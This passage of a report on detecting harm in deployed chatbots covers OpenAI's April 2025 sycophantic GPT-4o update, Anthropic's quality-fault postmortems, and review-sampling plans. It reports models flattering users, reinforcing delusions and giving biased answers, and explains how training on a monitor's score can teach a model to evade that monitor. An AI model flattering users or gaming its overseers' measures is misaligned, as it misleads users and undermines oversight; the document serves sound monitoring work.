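Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is affordable because a company only has to estimate frequencies, which takes a small sample. Software could pick out the conversations about medicine, and a doctor would then judge whether the answers were right. They are right about the cost for common problems such as wrong medical advice. If 5% of medical answers are wrong, doctors could estimate that share to within about one percentage point by reading 2,000 answers. For a harm as rare as one in 10,000, even a large company would struggle to publish more than an upper limit on its frequency.

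They expect companies to resist for other reasons too, including the cost of experts in many languages and the legal risk of admitting to harm. They accept that nobody can report on open models that people run at home, but think companies that host those models for others should publish figures.

OpenAI's 0.15% figure for signs of suicidal planning, the subject of ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, estimates how many users are at risk. Like some other published numbers, it looks like a harm estimate, but it doesn't show how many users ChatGPT has harmed or helped. To interpret it, a reader would also need the definition of those signs, the sample size, the classifier's recall and specificity on current traffic, and a range instead of a single number.

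OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, published on the same day as the institute's tests, contains even less about harm. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. A small group could still be in serious trouble even with an average this low. The company also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. This would show that reminders work only if fewer teenagers stopped without one. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group.

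Published estimates could also discourage companies from looking for harm. If two companies have the same true rate of harm, but one finds 80% of the harm in its sample and the other finds 20%, the more careful company will appear to have four times as much. Any requirement to publish estimates should therefore cover the accuracy of the human reviewers and software that produced them. Outside experts could check that accuracy by relabelling part of the sample, with names and other private details removed.

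## Combining the channels and acting when they disagree

An operator that knows how much each channel misses must still decide what to do when the channels disagree. Automated metrics may show no problem while users complain, or users may love a model that worries the company's own testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced such disagreements and later published unusually detailed accounts of them.

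### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a ChatGPT update had to pass at the time. The company ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions. Experienced staff talked to it and judged how it felt, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

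The April update did well on the fixed tests. According to Khaleej Times, trial users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of the expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but their objection was vague, and OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to roll out the update |
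| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users mocked the chatbot's flattery while staff watched early usage and feedback. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow |
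| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its full account |

The Tuesday announcement comes from MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Khaleej Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

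#### How the ratings caused the fault and then hid it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

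An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × predicted user rating,

and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | Predicted rating | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once w passes one third, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still prefers the honest one.

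The A/B test could not expose this because it also relied on what users liked. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in a trial too. OpenAI had built many versions of the update and chose the one that trial users liked best, which would have favoured flattery even if the training had used no ratings.

The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

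#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future.

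In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but some users never tire of it. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model every day.

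Restoring the previous version did not remove the problem either. That version dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new model with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. The mockery died down after the rollback, but users kept having delusional conversations through the spring and summer.

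### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes the opposite conflict. Users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while the company's tests showed nothing wrong.

The complaints began in early August, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. It found three separate faults in the systems that run Claude:

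| Fault | Effect | Dates in 2025 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix reaching all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | 30 to 42 days |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | 25 August to 2 September | 8 days |
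| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and up to 18 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic confirmed the word-selection fault only for Haiku 3.5, but it reversed the change for Opus 3 after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. Sources differ slightly on the end dates. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, gives 5 September for Haiku 3.5.

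#### Why the complaints were hard to read

The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Suppose, with invented rates, that users complain about one normal answer in 1,000 and one degraded answer in 100. With 0.8% of answers degraded, complaints would rise by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation, but with 16% degraded they would more than double.

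Users' reports also conflicted, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had serious problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, which is far more alarming than 0.8% of requests. An operator that counted only requests would have missed how many users were affected.

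#### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The word-selection fault was also erratic, so the same request could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. In August, engineers removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding the fault, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

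Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so an engineer who saw a complaint on social media might have no conversation to examine. Users can solve much of this problem by reporting through the product. Anthropic asked them to do so and promised better tools for investigating public complaints without weakening privacy. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where they could catch faults like the misrouting.

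### The same conflict at OpenAI and again at Anthropic

In October 2025, public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, were rising, but the company's main product metrics and its staff's own use showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week testing possible explanations and found several small faults rather than one large one. These included slightly worse performance on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

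In one disagreement, users reported that Codex was taking much longer to finish tasks, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. When the team looked at sessions that users had reported, it found the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which could make the whole task slow even when each response was fast.

The Codex team also improved its feedback command so that a report identified the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. This is probably the most useful idea in these accounts, because a rise in complaints about one group of servers can stand out even when the total has barely changed.

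Anthropic went through much the same thing again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code did less reasoning by default, which made it faster. Anthropic had expected only a slight loss of quality.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
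- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made it worse at programming. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), employees and the public were using different versions of the product. But Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files from her own records and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

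These cases are strong evidence that complaints can reveal quality faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence of how often complaints are right, because companies have little reason to publish investigations that found nothing.

### Which signal should be able to stop a launch

The April update shows what can go wrong when a company requires its signals to agree, or lets the most precise one override the others. A specific objection from an experienced tester should be enough to pause a launch. The company can then build a test for the behaviour in question, and should base its launch decision on the result.

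The case for this depends on costs. A pause is worthwhile if

chance that the objection is right × cost of a bad launch > cost of the pause.

If a bad launch would do 20 times as much damage as a week's delay, the objection justifies the delay if it has at least a 1 in 20 chance of being right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a bad launch could do a great deal of damage. During a delay, the old model would have kept working.

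Testers can object to almost anything, and a new tone often feels wrong at first, so an operator can ask them to name the behaviour and supply a few conversations that show it. The operator can also record past objections and how they turned out, then calculate the chance in the formula from the results.

A good A/B result shouldn't override a tester's objection unless the A/B test measured the behaviour the tester objected to. OpenAI later improved its testing by measuring sycophancy directly in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

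After launch, one confirmed case should be enough to act on if the harm is severe, whichever channel it comes from. A surge of complaints about something milder should start an investigation even when the metrics look normal. The operator should decide in advance who has the authority to take these steps. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' survey said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". At OpenAI, employees who wanted to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting could only urge their managers to do it.

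### When silence counts as evidence

A clean result is reassuring only if the channel would probably have found the problem. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has a certain fault, and a test for it finds nothing. If the test never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is

p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p),

where p is the original 20% and r is the test's recall for that fault. With a recall of 90%, the chance falls to about 2%. With a recall of 5%, it is still 19%, so the clean result has told the operator almost nothing. OpenAI's fixed tests in April 2025 were close to the second case, because none of them specifically tracked sycophancy.

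OpenAI has since added this caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a clarification that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The same reasoning applies to complaints. If nobody reports stray Thai characters in the week after a repair, the repair has probably worked, because users notice such errors at once and have no reason to keep quiet. A week without complaints about flattery is much weaker evidence that a repair has worked. A lack of complaints from non-users is no evidence if they have no form to fill in or the form has stopped working. Staff should therefore regularly send a test report through every form.

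High ratings can even be a warning. If thumbs-up ratings and daily use jump after an update without any improvement in accuracy or usefulness, someone should read a sample of conversations to find out what users are enjoying.

Agreement between channels also needs careful interpretation. In April 2025, the trial users' ratings, preferences and daily return rates agreed, but all three depended on how much people liked the model, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Complaints and Sheahan's search for worsening moods also overlap, since both depend on a user being unhappy.

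### Why a training measure should not be the alarm

When a company trains a model to score well on a measure, the model may learn the behaviour the measure is supposed to detect or something else that raises the score, and the measure can't distinguish the two. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something.

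The thumbs-up data is the clearest example, but a measure designed to catch a fault can fail in the same way. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. It then reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and testing. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid phrases that the scorer detected, while still agreeing with users in subtler ways. The large fall in live traffic is encouraging, but part of it could have the same explanation if the same software scored those answers.

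Operators can reduce this risk by keeping one measure that never influences training. For example, human readers could rate a random sample of conversations for flattery each month. The team that trains the model should not see individual ratings or use the ratings to choose between candidate models, because choosing is also a form of optimisation. If a team tests 20 versions and launches the one with the lowest flattery score, that score is low partly because of luck.

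The separate measure also needs protection from commercial pressure. Khaleej Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target rewards the qualities that made the April update popular with trial users.

### What each channel finds

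The table below applies the evidence to ten kinds of harm. It assumes the operator has good current tools, reviewers who read flagged conversations and a small random sample, and complaint forms for users and non-users. The marks are judgements, because hardly anyone has published recall figures for live traffic.

| Harm | Automated metrics | Human review | Complaints and ratings | Strength of evidence |
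|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Usually finds: fingerprints match listed copies | Sometimes finds: people confirm matches, but the images are too rare for random samples | Reliably misses: the user wants the image and nobody else sees it | Strong for low false alarms, weaker for recall |
| Self-harm | Sometimes finds: explicit messages are easier than hints | Sometimes finds: people can judge risk, if the flag reaches them | Reliably misses: people in crisis seldom report, and families often learn too late | Moderate: tests on a few accounts and allegations in lawsuits |
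| Gradual delusion | Sometimes finds: the pattern shows over many messages, not in one | Sometimes finds: obvious in a full transcript, but few reviewers get one | Sometimes finds: reports come late or from relatives, and ratings mislead | Moderate: one detailed transcript and many unverified accounts |
| Flattery | Usually finds: works well once the operator has a test for it | Sometimes finds: testers sensed it in April 2025 | Sometimes finds: extreme cases draw ridicule, but ratings reward milder ones | Strong that ratings mislead, moderate for the rest |
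| Wrong advice acted on later | Sometimes finds: software can check facts but not what the user did | Sometimes finds: needs an expert reader | Sometimes finds: only after something exposes the mistake | Moderate for errors, weak for the resulting harm |
| Unequal treatment | Usually finds: compares answers to the same request | Reliably misses: one answer reveals nothing | Reliably misses: users can't see what others received | Strong for names, weak for dialect and other cues |
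| Coordinated misuse | Sometimes finds: clustering groups similar requests | Sometimes finds: investigators can follow outside leads | Reliably misses: the users are the culprits, and targets can't identify the product | Moderate: real cases, but no count of those missed |
| Faked images of non-users | Sometimes finds: recognises nudity but not lack of consent | Sometimes finds: a small sample is enough if the abuse is common | Sometimes finds: only if victims discover the image and can identify the product | Moderate: mainly one very large public case |
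| Planned violence | Sometimes finds: flags explicit scenes but can miss a returning user | Sometimes finds: reviewers disagree about intent | Reliably misses: the planner won't report it, and others can't see it | Weak: few known cases and no data on false alarms |
| Quality faults | Sometimes finds: small faults disappear in averages | Reliably misses: safety reviewers look for other things, and one poor answer looks like chance | Usually finds: users notice and have every reason to complain | Strong: investigations at two companies |

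Human review never gets the top rating, because people can read only a tiny share of conversations. It is most useful for checking findings from the other channels and for noticing problems that nobody has built a test for.

Software's rating for detecting wrong advice is based partly on OpenAI's tests of an automated fact-checker with web access. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the software tended to catch more real errors, so human readers may be the weaker check on simple factual claims. However, neither method could show whether the user had followed the advice.

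The mark for unequal treatment depends on the operator continuing to run the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a version with more than 600 prompts, chosen because an earlier model had often given biased answers to them. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use. This is reasonable for comparing one model with the next, but it assumes that the test elicits ten times as much bias as real traffic does.

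Software can also look for several of these harms before a model is released. OpenAI replays recent conversations through a new model to check for large increases in bad behaviour. The method is less suited to detecting small increases, because traffic changes and the original setting is hard to recreate. In its published tests, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour and searched for new kinds of unintended behaviour. It used conversations only from people who allow such use of their data.

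### A plan for 1,000 readings a day

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day, and its reviewers can read 1,000 of them. The inputs in this example are invented, and an operator would replace them with its own.

The service has two problems. One is acute harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, which occurs in 100 conversations a day. This rate is plausible. For comparison, OpenAI estimated before release that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs before other safeguards act. To detect acute harm, the operator uses a classifier and a model judge with the same accuracy as in the earlier cascade example.

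The operator doesn't know about the other problem. In one in 200 conversations, or 5,000 a day, the chatbot convinces a user of something false that they are pleased to hear. No classifier is designed to detect this, and almost nobody complains.

The operator also receives 120 complaints a day that mention possible harm, after software has sorted out billing questions and the like. Non-users send 50 notices. Reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they read. The plan is:

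| Source | Readings | Harmful cases among them | Cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that the model judge confirmed | 580 | 81 | 65 |
| Random conversations from the remaining traffic | 250 | about 1 | 1 |
| Complaints from users | 120 | 30 | 24 |
| Notices from non-users | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 122 | 98 |

#### Why not read more flags?

The flags produce by far the most cases, but reading only flags would find fewer cases overall. The model judge passes on only about 580, so the other 420 readings would have to come from the roughly 9,500 flags it rejected, which contain nine harmful conversations. Reviewers would recognise one of those about every three days. The same 420 readings find 33 cases a day when allocated as in the table.

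Complaints deserve nearly as high a priority as flags. In this example, one complaint in four leads to a real case, while about one flag in seven is confirmed. Some complaints will also reveal kinds of harm that the classifier doesn't cover. Notices from non-users take longer than ordinary readings because staff first have to trace the output, so an operator might count each notice as two or three readings.

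#### What the random readings are for

Reviewers find only one case a day in the 250 random readings, but that case represents a problem of 5,000 conversations a day, while the 65 cases from flags represent a problem of 100. After 30 days, the reviewers would have found about 30 cases in the random readings, enough to recognise a pattern and estimate that it affects between 3,400 and 7,100 conversations a day. The operator could then define the harm, build a classifier for it and start flagging it.

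The random sample is almost useless for finding acute harm that the software missed. Nineteen such conversations remain in the unread traffic each day, and reviewers would find one about every nine months. Planted test cases measure how much the software misses better than the sample does, and they take little reading time if staff stop them once they trigger a flag.

Planted cases also help explain why the channels disagree. Suppose confirmed flags fall from 580 a day to 300 after an update, while complaints stay level. The new model may be safer, or it may write in a style the classifier no longer recognises. If the system caught 160 of 200 planted cases before the update and catches only 80 when staff rewrite them in the new model's style, flags probably fell because the classifier is missing more harmful outputs.

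#### Changing the plan for a launch

Before a launch, the operator can use the random readings to run the trial that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. The operator gives the new model to 1% of users for a week. Each day, reviewers read 125 random conversations with the new model and 125 with the old one, without knowing which model they are reading, and mark any in which the chatbot flatters the user.

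Over the week, the reviewers read 875 conversations from each group. If flattery appears in 10% of the old model's conversations and 20% of the new one's, they will mark about 88 and 175, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Even a rise from 10% to 13% would be about twice the difference that chance typically produces. The result doesn't depend on users' ratings, so it can contradict them.

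Long conversations need a separate arrangement, because reading one of 100,000 words would take nearly seven hours, the time of more than 130 of the plan's three-minute readings. The operator could ask reviewers to read the beginning, the end and a few randomly chosen passages of each long conversation in the sample. That would take perhaps the time of five readings, and reviewers might notice if the chatbot's manner had changed along the way.
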